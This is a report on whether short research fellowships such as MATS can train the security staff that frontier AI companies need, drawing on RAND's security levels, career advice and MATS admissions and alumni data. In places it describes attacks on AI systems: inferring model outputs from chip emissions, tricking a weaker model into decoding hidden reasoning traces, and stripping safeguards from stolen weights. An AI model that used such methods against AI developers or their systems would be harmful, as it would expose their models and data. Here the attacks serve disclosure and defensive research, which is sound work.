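# Research fellowships and the shortage of AI security expertise

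## Two kinds of AI security work and the question of who can do them

Information security is the work of protecting computer systems and data from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Banks and armies have employed people to do it for decades. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, need the same protection against unusually strong attackers. Many of the people who worry most about AI risk come from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alignment researchers have mostly entered their field through research fellowships lasting a few months, while security practitioners have mostly learned on the job. Anyone who wants to improve frontier companies' security must therefore decide whether fellowships can train security staff too, or whether the companies must hire people who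 already have experience.

### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying those costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The thief also needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent for roughly 750 words.

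A government has several reasons to want such a file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with the help of security staff from frontier companies, is most concerned with models that can automate AI research. A state that held one could speed up its own AI development, and it would also have reason to stop a rival from doing so. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by two of the RAND report's authors, Lahav and Nevo stressed that someone who holds the weights can fairly easily strip out many of a model's safeguards, which undoes its developers' work to make it safe. There is some evidence of foreign demand for what American models can do. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that US security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were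 extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, in which a company trains a new model on another model's outputs. Distillation needs no access to the weights, so the warning is little evidence either way about whether anyone has stolen them.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of getting at model weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A system at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs, and one at level 2 most professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort. Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024, but Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of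 reaching it by 2028 or 2029. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. But Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using novel chains of unknown software flaws, adding that no frontier developer met that bar.

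A company could employ every specialist it wanted and still stay at level 3 because it would not accept slower development, so this standing doesn't prove that the companies lack people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that to improve it they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten their supply chains and restrict what employees can reach. Mehta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that all of this could slow the development of models. RAND's experts also disagreed most about the measures that would reduce a company's productivity.

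The case for a shortage of people has to rest on other evidence, some of it from career advisers. *AI security*, a 2026 guide from the high-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes security experience as scarce within AI safety, and the combination of security skill and AI expertise as relatively rare even inside frontier companies. The guide aims to recruit people into the field, so its estimate of demand deserves some caution.

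### Research and operations

AI security research is work intended for publication that studies attacks on AI systems, the use of AI in attack and defence, or hardware and software that could protect AI. For example, a researcher might set up a radio receiver or a power meter beside a chip that is running a language model. Many large models contain sub-networks called "experts" and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. If different experts leave different traces in the chip's radio emissions, power draw or sound, the researcher can infer from those traces which experts ran, and guess from that what the model wrote. MATS, a research fellowship best known for alignment work, has offered this project. A researcher who takes it on risks losing a few months of work but might find a leak that chip designers can close.

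Security engineering and operations means building, running and defending an organisation's real systems day to day, including responding to intrusions. For example, a frontier company might set a trap, called a honeypot, by leaving a fake copy of its weights on a server that no employee has any reason to open. (RAND included honeypots at level 3, while noting that many experts think them ineffective.) If something reads the file, an incident responder has to judge whether the alarm is real, trace the account or machine behind it through the logs, shut the intruder out without cutting off customers, and find the flaw that let the intruder in. The responder works on production systems, meaning systems in real use rather than ones built for training or research, so a clumsy response can destroy evidence or take down a service people depend on. People outside the company usually never read an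 account of the response.

RAND's staffing guidance suggests that this work depends heavily on people who have done it before. At level 2, a qualified team should be on call around the clock. At level 3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, and at least one of them should have hands-on experience with attackers as capable as a state's. At level 4, the team grows to about 100. At least ten should have that experience, in attack as well as defence, and a significant number should be able to find unknown flaws in software used worldwide. RAND meant these numbers as a rough guide, and nobody has tested whether ten such people do better than five. Still, RAND asked for practical experience at the higher levels, and it is hard to see how anyone could get that in a classroom.

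Recent failures at frontier companies also look more like lapses in operations than gaps in research. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists three at Anthropic within about two months. A misconfigured content management system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, before the company meant to announce it. Later the same month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access. Careful administration could have prevented all three without new research. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, also broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

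Better administration alone will not reach level 5, though. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on the model, but concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary. They also find that current AI chips lack some of the protections that level 5 would require. Those are research problems. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help, which laboratory experiments will not settle. The task force behind the draft recruited for this mix of problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists security researchers alongside the companies' own security engineers, hardware engineers and specialists in running large software systems.

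People use "AI security" for both kinds of work, and for much else. Lahav and Nevo proposed it as a broad term for everything between AI and security, including fundraising and recruitment for the field. The 80,000 Hours guide separates research roles from engineering and defence roles but puts both under that heading, along with policy advisers and company founders. MATS distinguishes its systems security track, which it describes as "literally securing the systems that advanced AI runs on", from the "AI security" that deals with jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

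That line separates the behaviour of a model from the machines that run it, not research from operations. The project with the radio receiver is research even though it concerns real hardware, and a fellow could spend months studying how to protect data centres without ever being responsible for one. A claim about what fellowships can do for "AI security" may therefore be true of operations but false of research, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

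### Two ways into the work

A research fellowship is a funded programme, usually of ten weeks to six months, in which a mentor guides a newcomer through a research project. They choose a question small enough to answer in that time. The fellow does most of the work alone or in a small team, talks to the mentor perhaps once or twice a week, and finishes with a paper, prototype or demonstration that outsiders, including future employers, can judge for themselves. The format works well when a few months is long enough to learn something and mistakes harm nobody.

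The other route has no fixed length and often no curriculum. A practitioner typically starts in a junior post in industry or government and takes on more important systems as colleagues come to trust their judgement. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to put in writing, such as a sense of which alarms deserve attention. 80,000 Hours argues that it also takes time and practice to develop a "security mindset", a habit of looking for ways any system could fail. Many practitioners also collect certifications, which professional bodies and training companies award to people who pass an exam and sometimes also prove they have work experience. Some hold a security clearance, which shows that a government trusts them with classified information but does not measure their skill.

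### The claim, and how to test it

This report tests the claim that research fellowships could not supply the security expertise that frontier AI companies need. Supporters of the claim can point out that a fellowship lasts months, while RAND's level 4 team needs people who have faced state attackers. People gain that experience on production systems, and companies have good reason to keep short-term visitors away from those. The 80,000 Hours guide adds that most people will learn the necessary AI background far more easily than they will learn security. If that is right, the quick way to get someone who knows both is to hire a security professional and teach them about AI.

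Yet the same guide recommends fellowships, including MATS, to early-career people who want to enter AI security. The two pieces of advice are consistent if fellowships lead mainly to research, if newcomers begin their training in a fellowship and complete it in later jobs, or if fellowships admit people who are already skilled. MATS asks applicants to its security track for "real depth in systems or security work", and names corporate security teams and government security work among the backgrounds of strong candidates. When an engineer with that background completes a fellowship and joins a frontier company, the company gains a defender, but the fellowship has redirected expertise that someone else produced.

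Redirecting people can be worth paying for. 80,000 Hours considers a focus on catastrophic risk an asset in applicants, because few security professionals concentrate on the worst cases. A fellowship may be a good place to find or encourage people who take a job chiefly to reduce such risk. The question of who can do this work matters to funders, several of which support new organisations in this area, including Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025).

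"Could not" is also a stronger claim than "have not". Security fellowships are new, and a short list of graduates in operations jobs might reflect nothing more than their age. To support the stronger claim one would need a reason why the format itself fails, such as the lack of access to production systems. Against it, a handful of people who entered without security experience and left able to defend a real system would count for a lot. Five questions help to tell what any given training route, fellowship or otherwise, can contribute:

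1. Who enters? A programme that admits experienced engineers may place its graduates well whatever it teaches them.
2. How long does it take? The honest count includes the years of experience that the entry requirements assume.
3. Do learners practise on production systems? In an exercise someone has usually planted the flaw and knows the answer, and no customer suffers if the learner misses it.
4. How do they prove their skill? A published paper is good evidence that its author can do research, and much weaker evidence that they can handle an intrusion at night.
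5. Where do people go next? A post defending a frontier company's systems bears directly on the claim about operations. A research post bears on research, and another fellowship leaves the matter open.

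## Open Philanthropy's search for a security expert and the career advice that followed

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, began looking for a full-time information security expert. It still had none in June 2019, when two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser (2019), explained why in a post called *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people trade advice on doing as much good as they can with their money and careers. "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk, which for Zabel and Muehlhauser meant mainly advanced AI and engineered pandemics. They gave their own views, not the organisation's. Career advisers have built on the post ever since, though by 2026 they had nearly reversed its main recommendation.

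### An unusual vacancy

Open Philanthropy wanted a security expert who would spend much of their time helping the organisations it funded. The expert would have worked out which security measures were feasible for these grantees and how far each would deter an attacker, and helped put the measures in place. A grantee studying gaps in defences against a pathogen, for instance, might produce notes that would be useful to a bioweapons programme. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought states were the most likely to mount sophisticated cyberattacks, so the expert would have had to plan for very capable intruders. Open Philanthropy also wanted the expert to build up a field of security experts who cared about catastrophic risk.

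Senior security professionals, including candidates for the job, repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that it was a seller's market. Talented experts could often choose among jobs running large teams on interesting systems, with six- to seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's job did not match a well-known title, which put off cautious candidates, and it would probably bring less prestige than one at a large technology company. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge applicants with confidence. It was wary about whom it hired because that person would see sensitive information and learn the weaknesses in its grantees' systems, and because grantees might feel obliged to work with someone their funder sent, even if they had misgivings.

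In the discussion under the post, a reader who had hired consultants, and found it no harder than other hiring, asked why they wouldn't suffice. The authors replied that they had tried a few and that it hadn't met their needs. They wanted what some organisations call a security officer, someone who thinks through unusual threats, designs partly custom defences against them, finds out how much inconvenience staff will tolerate, and trains them. They had found that even experienced experts did not readily adapt their standard thinking to these threats.

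Open Philanthropy's search is weaker evidence of a general shortage than it first appears, because it was one employer's preliminary search for an unusual job and most of the obstacles were specific to that employer. A frontier AI company can offer a recognised title, a large team and a lot of money, and its own security staff can interview the candidates. Only the seller's market and the worry about access to secrets clearly apply to such companies too. Pay may also have mattered more than the post suggested. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session about a later hiring round, staff said they aimed to pay at the 75th percentile in a survey of large foundations and did not try to compete with technology or finance. If the policy was similar in 2018, an expert at the top of the market would have had to take a large pay cut.

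By 2023 Open Philanthropy had also become flexible about experience. That year it advertised for a Security Associate or Lead to deal with "significant" security bottlenecks on its biosecurity team, at roughly $114,000 to $146,000 a year. The work included providing secure IT systems and responding to incidents. Open Philanthropy wanted a quick learner who shared the team's mission of preventing biological catastrophes, and it considered experience in security roles ideal but not required. So at least one employer with sensitive information thought that a newcomer with the right motives might be able to look after real systems. But the advert shows only whom the employer would consider, and a small team of grantmakers and researchers is much easier to defend than a company with thousands of machines and a product in constant use.

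In 2026 the funder was again looking for a security specialist, this time for a team that Muehlhauser leads. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* describes a different job from the earlier one, so this was not the eighth year of a single failed search. The new specialist would decide which AI security work to fund and would not personally secure anyone's systems. The organisation had already funded RAND's report on model weights. It called people, not money, its biggest constraint across all its work on catastrophic risk.

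### Train first, at Google or in government

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected vacancies like theirs to appeal more to people who take a job chiefly to reduce catastrophic risk. Such people would mind the lack of prestige less and might focus more on state attackers than equally skilled colleagues would. But too few of them knew any security. Zabel and Muehlhauser's best guess was that those with a technical background should first train on a top security team at Google or another large technology company, or "maybe" at an agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ, which spy on foreign communications and help defend their own countries' systems. Anyone who then failed to find a job related to catastrophic risk would still have a well-paid profession.

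They cautioned that they had not studied the path in depth, expected the training to be very challenging, and did not know how many of those who tried would succeed. When a reader asked what would make it challenging, they answered that the difficulty was mostly technical. The ability they had in mind was closer to coping with school mathematics than to rare brilliance.

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher and risk consultant, agreed about Google but doubted the government route for beginners. He expected junior government posts to offer less choice of problems and less good mentorship, although he thought senior ones at the NSA or in military intelligence would be valuable. One author replied that this was roughly the reason for the "maybe", but that government work was also attractive because someone with a strong security clearance might learn classified information about keeping out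 state hackers.

Ladish also guessed that useful early experience includes good technical mentorship, practice in attacking systems, responding to real threats, and getting people outside security to adopt new controls. These criteria can be applied to fellowships as well as jobs. A research fellowship provides mentorship and can easily include attacks on test systems. For the other two, a fellow would need an organisation that real attackers were trying to enter and colleagues whose habits had to change. Ladish had run security for an entire startup that took it seriously, and had found that such startups could provide this experience, but he thought most startups did not take security seriously.

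One reader responded to the post almost immediately by applying for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer at Google. Many research fellowships are no longer than that, so a placement of this length can at least give someone a start in operations if a company runs it and lets them into its security team. This person already worked at Google, though, and had presumably earned some trust there. Another reader later asked what the rotation had led to, but the thread contains no answer.

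Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that roughly 3 to 15 security experts were needed in 2019 in roles focused on catastrophic risk, mostly related to AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it was at least "plausible" it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated. AI projects have since grown enormously, and under RAND's guidance a single company at level 4 would have about 100 security staff. But RAND counted the whole security team, whereas the forecast covers only people whose role is to reduce catastrophic risk. Job adverts are also a poor test of the forecast, because an advert for a security engineer seldom makes clear whether the role is of that kind.

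Some people had advised against a career in security because there might be too few important jobs in it. The authors conceded that there were probably fewer than in AI policy, but thought that so few mission-motivated people would suit the work that even a good response might leave posts empty. Another commenter, who admitted to having little evidence, suspected that a career in security makes people good at their field less reliably than a career in machine learning does, so it might be worth persuading people already far into security to care about catastrophic risk. This could be hard too, since many of the security people this commenter knew thought such concerns were mistaken.

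### From forum post to priority path

In 2022 Ladish, who had by then joined Anthropic's security team, continued the argument in a post written with Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher. 80,000 Hours later added the post to its reading list on security careers. Ladish and Heim argued that states would try to hack the developers of very powerful AI and that keeping them out would take an extraordinary effort. Ladish considered it an open question whether even that would be enough. They urged alignment and governance researchers to start immediately with simple measures, such as keeping devices up to date and using strong authentication, and left advice on how to train for security work to a later post.

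*Information security in high-impact areas* (Bloomfield, 2023), an 80,000 Hours career review written with contributions from Ladish, gave fuller advice. A newcomer could study computing and then take a junior security job, or start on an IT help desk and move into security. Bloomfield advised spending the first few years somewhere with good security practices and experienced colleagues, to see what "things are supposed to look like" and why organisations fall short. Small organisations working on catastrophic risk often had nobody to teach a beginner. He preferred defensive jobs to jobs breaking into clients' systems, because a defender sees more of an organisation and learns how hard it is to put a recommendation into practice.

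All of this training happens on the job and takes years, but years of experience are only a rough measure of skill. Bloomfield warned that the time can be wasted, because many organisations have a security team mainly to satisfy regulators and customers. He thought it not uncommon for people on such teams to realise that they were making little difference.

80,000 Hours added information security to the careers it ranks highest in April 2023. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* mentions conversations with many people at important organisations, particularly AI companies, who often described security roles as very important but difficult to fill. These are second-hand reports from unnamed employers. Still, the companies had far more to offer than Open Philanthropy had in 2018, so low pay and an obscure job title cannot alone explain their difficulty.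 Many of the organisations also wanted staff who cared about reducing catastrophic risk. Insisting on this reduces the number of eligible candidates, which may explain some of the shortage.

In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours nearly reverses the advice of 2019. Zabel and Muehlhauser had wanted people who already worried about AI to learn security, whereas 80,000 Hours wants security professionals to learn about AI, which they can do on their own or at work. It considers AI the easier subject to learn, and argues that AI specialists no longer have the years it takes to learn to think like an attacker. 80,000 Hours narrowed its endorsement further during 2026. In June it simply recommended the career, but by October it was recommending it "for those with security experience", while still allowing for people who could gain that experience quickly.

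The advisers' comparison between the two kinds of learning is a judgement based on interviews and their study of the field. They did not measure how long anyone took to learn either subject. The comparison is also more convincing for some jobs than for others. Someone who reviews a company's access controls can do excellent work with a sketchy idea of how a language model is trained, but studying whether a model contains a hidden backdoor requires knowing a good deal more about training.

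The guide still gives early-career readers different advice. Besides fellowships such as MATS, it suggests becoming expert quickly in one narrow subfield or working at a leading academic or research organisation. These routes all lean towards research, which fits the view that operations work needs experience beginners lack, though the guide does not make that distinction itself. It also says that the field has far more junior than senior people, and that someone who joins a small AI safety organisation may find no colleague with a security background, so a beginner there would get little correction. Bloomfield's advice to spend the first years among experienced professionals still looks sounder for anyone who wants to defend systems.

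### Hiring people who do not share the mission

Bloomfield had claimed that security specialists do more good at organisations whose cause they understand, because standard security advice is designed around profit and regulation. A reader on the forum found this surprising and asked whether any organisation had actually reported a problem. If Bloomfield was wrong, the reader reasoned, AI safety organisations could hire ordinary professionals and explain their concerns to them, and few altruists would need to learn security.

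Someone with experience of such work replied with two cases. In the first, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to reduce the risk that a breach would stop it from achieving them. The contractors wrote the kind of security policies meant to reassure business customers, including the instruction to staff "don't be the reason [company] loses a sale". The company had clearly explained its motives for wanting security, and sales were not among them. But many companies say they care about more than money, so it was understandable that the contractors did not take this one literally.

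The second case was a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company about the harm that could follow if someone stole powerful technology from an AI startup. The head of security suggested, among other things, that AI companies buy insurance against a breach. The respondent objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The head of security first replied that nobody could sue the AI company over that anyway, but then agreed. The respondent thought this first reaction came from being unused to thinking about harm beyond the company's own survival, rather than from callousness.

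Two anecdotes cannot show how common the problem is, and the second partly supports the objector, since a short argument was enough to get the point across. The first is more troubling because explanation had already failed, and it resembles what happened when Open Philanthropy tried consultants. The respondent was still happy to use contractors for specific technical tasks, such as installing a security product, which require a lot of expertise but little judgement about the mission.

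A frontier company's aims are probably closer to those of outsiders. Its weights are extremely valuable, so even a professional who cares only about the business has strong reason to protect them from spies. The aims would differ more in decisions where most of the harm falls on the public, such as whether to slow development to guard against an unlikely theft by a state. Those decisions are largely up to the company's leaders, though a mission-motivated engineer in a less senior role can raise concerns.

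The objector also concluded from the two cases that, if the problem was that skilled people did not "get it", a few people who understood both sides could run a consultancy. They would advise organisations on how to choose, brief and manage contractors, who would do the security work. The world would then need relatively few mission-motivated security experts. A second commenter liked the idea but would have started with one or two organisations and expanded only if it worked there. This commenter also worried that consultants are not answerable for the result, and thought an internal head of security should have the power to decide and the knowledge to vet other people's advice. The commenter suggested that a consultancy might do the most good by helping organisations hire that person.

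One commenter with more than six years in the field said that a head of security can tell a chief executive that stealing all the company's intellectual property would currently cost about $100,000, and can then choose policies that fix this without annoying everyone. Another practitioner agreed that organisations needed more such people, but said that they tend to be senior and that the whole industry is short of them. People in effective altruism tend to be early or midway in their careers. So the consultancy and the head of security role both require the kind of person Open Philanthropy could not find in 2018.

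An argument between these two shows the kind of judgement involved. The first wanted organisations with strong AI to keep it on networks with no outside connection. The other thought AI research needs far too much outside data for that, and had heard from experts in industrial control systems that such gaps do not last, because people carry data across on infected USB sticks to get their work done. The first had worked on an isolated network in the Israeli army, which blocked USB sticks and gave people an approved way to move files. Both were drawing on systems that they, or people they had talked to, had seen in use. A beginner could have followed the argument but added little to it.

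### Someone who began in 2019

Suppose a software engineer read Zabel and Muehlhauser's post in June 2019 and joined a good security team that autumn. If Bloomfield is right that the first few years should be spent learning from others, the engineer would have been ready to move in 2022 or 2023, about when AI companies were telling 80,000 Hours that they struggled to fill security roles. By the end of 2026, the engineer would have seven years' experience. That is probably enough to lead the response to an intrusion or run security at a small organisation, though many companies would want someone more senior as head of security. The engineer would have had a fair chance of facing a state's hackers at Google or the NSA, but hardly any at a company with few serious enemies.

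They would also have had plenty of time to learn how AI systems work, which would have given them the combination of skills that the 2026 guide describes as rare. Ladish's career shows that it was possible to move from security into a frontier company, but he had a head start because he had already run a company's security before he commented on the post. The closest thing to a test of the advice is the case of the reader who joined the Google rotation, but outsiders can't tell how well it worked for that person. The 2018 search isn't evidence against fellowships that train people for security, because those fellowships came later.

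A newcomer who starts on the same path now will have seven years' experience at the end of 2033. Thiergart and colleagues' target for level 5 is 2028 or 2029. To meet it, frontier companies will have to rely mostly on people who started long ago, many of them for reasons unrelated to AI, unless some much shorter training can produce people who are good enough.

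## MATS and how a research fellowship makes alignment researchers

MATS trains people in months and, by its own count, has sent hundreds of them into AI safety, which makes it an obvious model for training security staff quickly. It began in late 2021 with about five participants from an introductory course, including Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs it. By September 2026, 631 researchers had taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, for summer 2026, and added a third cohort to its yearly schedule that autumn.

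### From application to job

Applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 first chose one or more of seven tracks, one of which was Systems Security. MATS asked them to describe their background, write two longer answers, name two references and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who wanted to run machine learning experiments then faced one or two further tests of research judgement and programming. The coding test takes three to five hours. Applicants who get through apply to "streams", which are sets of related projects under one or more mentors. Mentors may interview them or set them work. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, asks for a ten-hour research project. Finally, the mentors rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to match applicants to streams.

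MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to use the programme's internal records. Of these, 804 applied to particular mentors, 189 appeared on at least one mentor's ranking, and 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent of all applicants.

Fellows work full time, mostly in Berkeley or London, for 10 to 12 weeks. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS offers $6,400 a month as well as housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. In one large stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic and other organisations pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. After that, fellows typically meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager on MATS's staff also checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. Fellows submit a research plan during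 the fellowship and present a poster at a symposium at the end.

After the first ten weeks, about three quarters of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who may stay based on the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of the fellow's work, and expects those who stay to work much more independently (MATS, 2026).

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that a job candidate needs technical skill, a finished piece of work with their name on it, and a reference from someone the employer trusts. A single MATS project can supply the last two. Nina Panickssery, for example, joined in summer 2023 and wrote a paper on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity. The paper won an award at a leading conference, Anthropic hired her as a research scientist, and she has since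 mentored MATS fellows.

Some of the fellows' published work is security research. AI companies hide the step-by-step reasoning of their best models by sending it to customers as encrypted text, which the customer's software returns with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), a team that includes MATS fellows, found that they could give this text to a weaker model from the same company and trick it into writing out the reasoning in plain text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which MATS features on its website, reports that this worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The team also found 182 login credentials in reasoning that developers had unwittingly posted in public. They disclosed the flaw and proposed repairs. Frontier companies can use research like this, and the researchers seem to have needed only an ordinary customer's access to do it, but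 only people who work on the companies' production systems can make the repairs.

### What the alumni figures count

In autumn 2026 MATS stated that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", but did not explain how it got the figure. At the start of the year it had put the share at about 80 percent. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that this earlier figure was based on 446 fellows and included independent researchers who live on grants. The later figure covers more cohorts, so the drop does not necessarily mean that fellows were finding it harder to get work.

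In a 2024 survey, MATS received answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46 percent of them. Of those who answered, 49 percent were working or interning in alignment and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent. People who have found work in a field are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. If none of the alumni who didn't respond worked in alignment, the true share would be only about 36 percent. It is very unlikely to be that low, but the survey can't show where it falls between 36 and 78 percent.

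None of these figures separates security jobs from other jobs, or operations from research. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers, but someone at Anthropic might be studying deceptive models or securing the servers. The MATS website profiles 13 alumni, and judging by the descriptions, none of them has a job defending computer systems. This is weak evidence, since an organisation recruiting researchers would naturally profile researchers. Still, MATS has published nothing that would let an outsider count the alumni who do have such jobs.

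### Ninety percent of the way there

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) explains why MATS relies heavily on identifying people who already have most of the skills they need. Those skills usually take years to develop, and the programme's main research phase then lasted ten weeks. MATS found it more reliable to admit people who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. The paper also reports on interviews with 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about the kinds of people AI safety needed.

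The figure is not meant literally, but it is instructive to treat it that way. Ten weeks is a tenth of about two years. If a skill takes seven years to acquire, ten weeks is less than 3 percent of that time.

Universities and technology companies provide most of the training that alignment researchers receive before MATS. MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone who has already done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, in a subject such as machine learning, mathematics or physics. (People heading for policy work need a different background.) Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average, and that many people who want to enter the field should stay in academia. When he spoke, the median fellow was 27, about 15 percent of fellows had a doctorate, and 20 percent had not finished a first degree. MATS gives its fellows a problem in alignment,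 a mentor, and colleagues who criticise their ideas.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 49 percent credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, and 38 percent with giving them a record that employers could recognise. *MATS fellow selection* reports that improved skill was still the most common answer in 2025, chosen by 32 alumni, while 30 chose a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, and nobody has compared fellows with similar applicants whom MATS turned away.

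It is also uncertain how well MATS selects fellows. Over three cohorts, applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who would get in, but *MATS fellow selection* found practically no relation between those scores and mentors' later ratings. A wider set of application data accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, in regressions on 55 to 67 fellows each. The tests may still be useful, because only people who got in have ratings, and most of them had good scores. A test could therefore be excellent at keeping out people who can't program and still fail to rank those who can. The selection process changed over four cohorts, but mentors' average ratings barely did. The analysis concludes that the pool of applicants limits the quality of a cohort more than the scoring method does.

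### A skill that few applicants bring

If the applicant pool sets the limit, a programme like MATS can supply a skill only when enough applicants have already learned most of it elsewhere. Every year universities produce thousands of people who can run experiments and write them up, and some of them care about AI risk. Fewer people have defended a large network against capable attackers, and most of them are further into their careers and have more to lose by applying. MATS's current stipend is equivalent to about $77,000 a year, plus room and board, while Kidd guessed that even junior software engineers at frontier companies earn about $350,000. About 30 percent of the alumni in the 2024 survey would have come without a stipend, but they wanted to enter alignment research. A security engineer who has never thought much about AI risk has less reason to accept lower pay.

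MATS could instead admit people with little security experience. They would learn something in ten weeks, and more in a year with the extension, but MATS would have to do most of the training itself, and it had decided that this was unreliable even for research.

The admissions figures suggest that the pool may be thin. The track closest to security in summer 2026 was probably Compute Infrastructure. *MATS fellow selection* reports that 277 people applied to it and 6 received offers, while 1,683 applied to the track for machine learning experiments and 107 received offers. Some people applied to both, so an offer may have come from a mentor in the other track, and a shortage of mentors could explain part of the difference. But 23 percent of the Compute Infrastructure applicants failed the first screening, in which mentors play no part, compared with 5 percent of the others.

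MATS was not looking for security practitioners in 2024 either. yams and colleagues sorted the people AI safety needs into three types. Connectors invent new lines of research by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run one experiment after another quickly and use each result to plan the next one. Amplifiers manage people and projects so that others can do more. Iterators were most in demand, and many interviewees said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". MATS decided to favour Iterators because they are comparatively easy to recognise, train and place.

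A defender of production systems is none of these, and the report never mentions security. MATS asked about organisations that do AI safety research and, within companies, about the safety teams. The head of a research team, asked whom to hire, will mostly describe researchers. The omission therefore doesn't show that frontier companies had no need of security staff. It is better evidence of how MATS saw its job, which was to supply research teams and adjust its admissions to suit them.

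Of the three, the Amplifier is most like a security practitioner. According to yams and colleagues, Amplifiers develop in ordinary jobs as they take on more responsibility, and organisations often successfully hire outsiders who know little about AI safety for these roles. The report therefore suggests that AI safety may not need special training for Amplifiers. 80,000 Hours now similarly advises security professionals to learn their trade before they learn about AI. Neither group regards a research fellowship as the main way to acquire such skills.

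### Scarce mentors and closed systems

In the last quarter of 2025 MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS presents the results as a synthesis of impressions, with no statistics, and again says nothing about security staff. What had become scarce was senior people who could supervise others. An employer with nobody free to teach will hire only people who need little teaching, and employers trusted the word of a colleague who had worked with a candidate more than degrees, interviews or even publications. (Ordinary academic references did not impress them, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".)

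Fellowships help such employers because a mentor watches someone work for months and can then give an informed opinion. Some employers thought even three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others would have preferred four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people.

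A security fellowship would probably suffer more from the shortage of mentors, because the best mentors would be experienced defenders, whose time with fellows would be time away from defending. MATS's way of choosing mentors may not help either. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a committee of 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates prospective mentors, and that its ratings are the main influence on which tracks MATS runs. He acknowledged that the committee might be biased, and said MATS makes some exceptions for breadth. References may also carry less weight in another profession. A well-known alignment researcher's praise counts for a lot with other alignment teams, but a head of security wants to know how the candidate behaves during an intrusion, which the mentor has probably never seen.

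At frontier companies, some safety staff do research and others build the results into products. The second group has to make a model refuse harmful requests, for example, without making it worse at following instructions or writing code. MATS concluded from the same interviews that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs" and requires skills that engineers typically develop over years in industry. More mentors would not remove this obstacle, and companies mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ, who know the systems and the standards.

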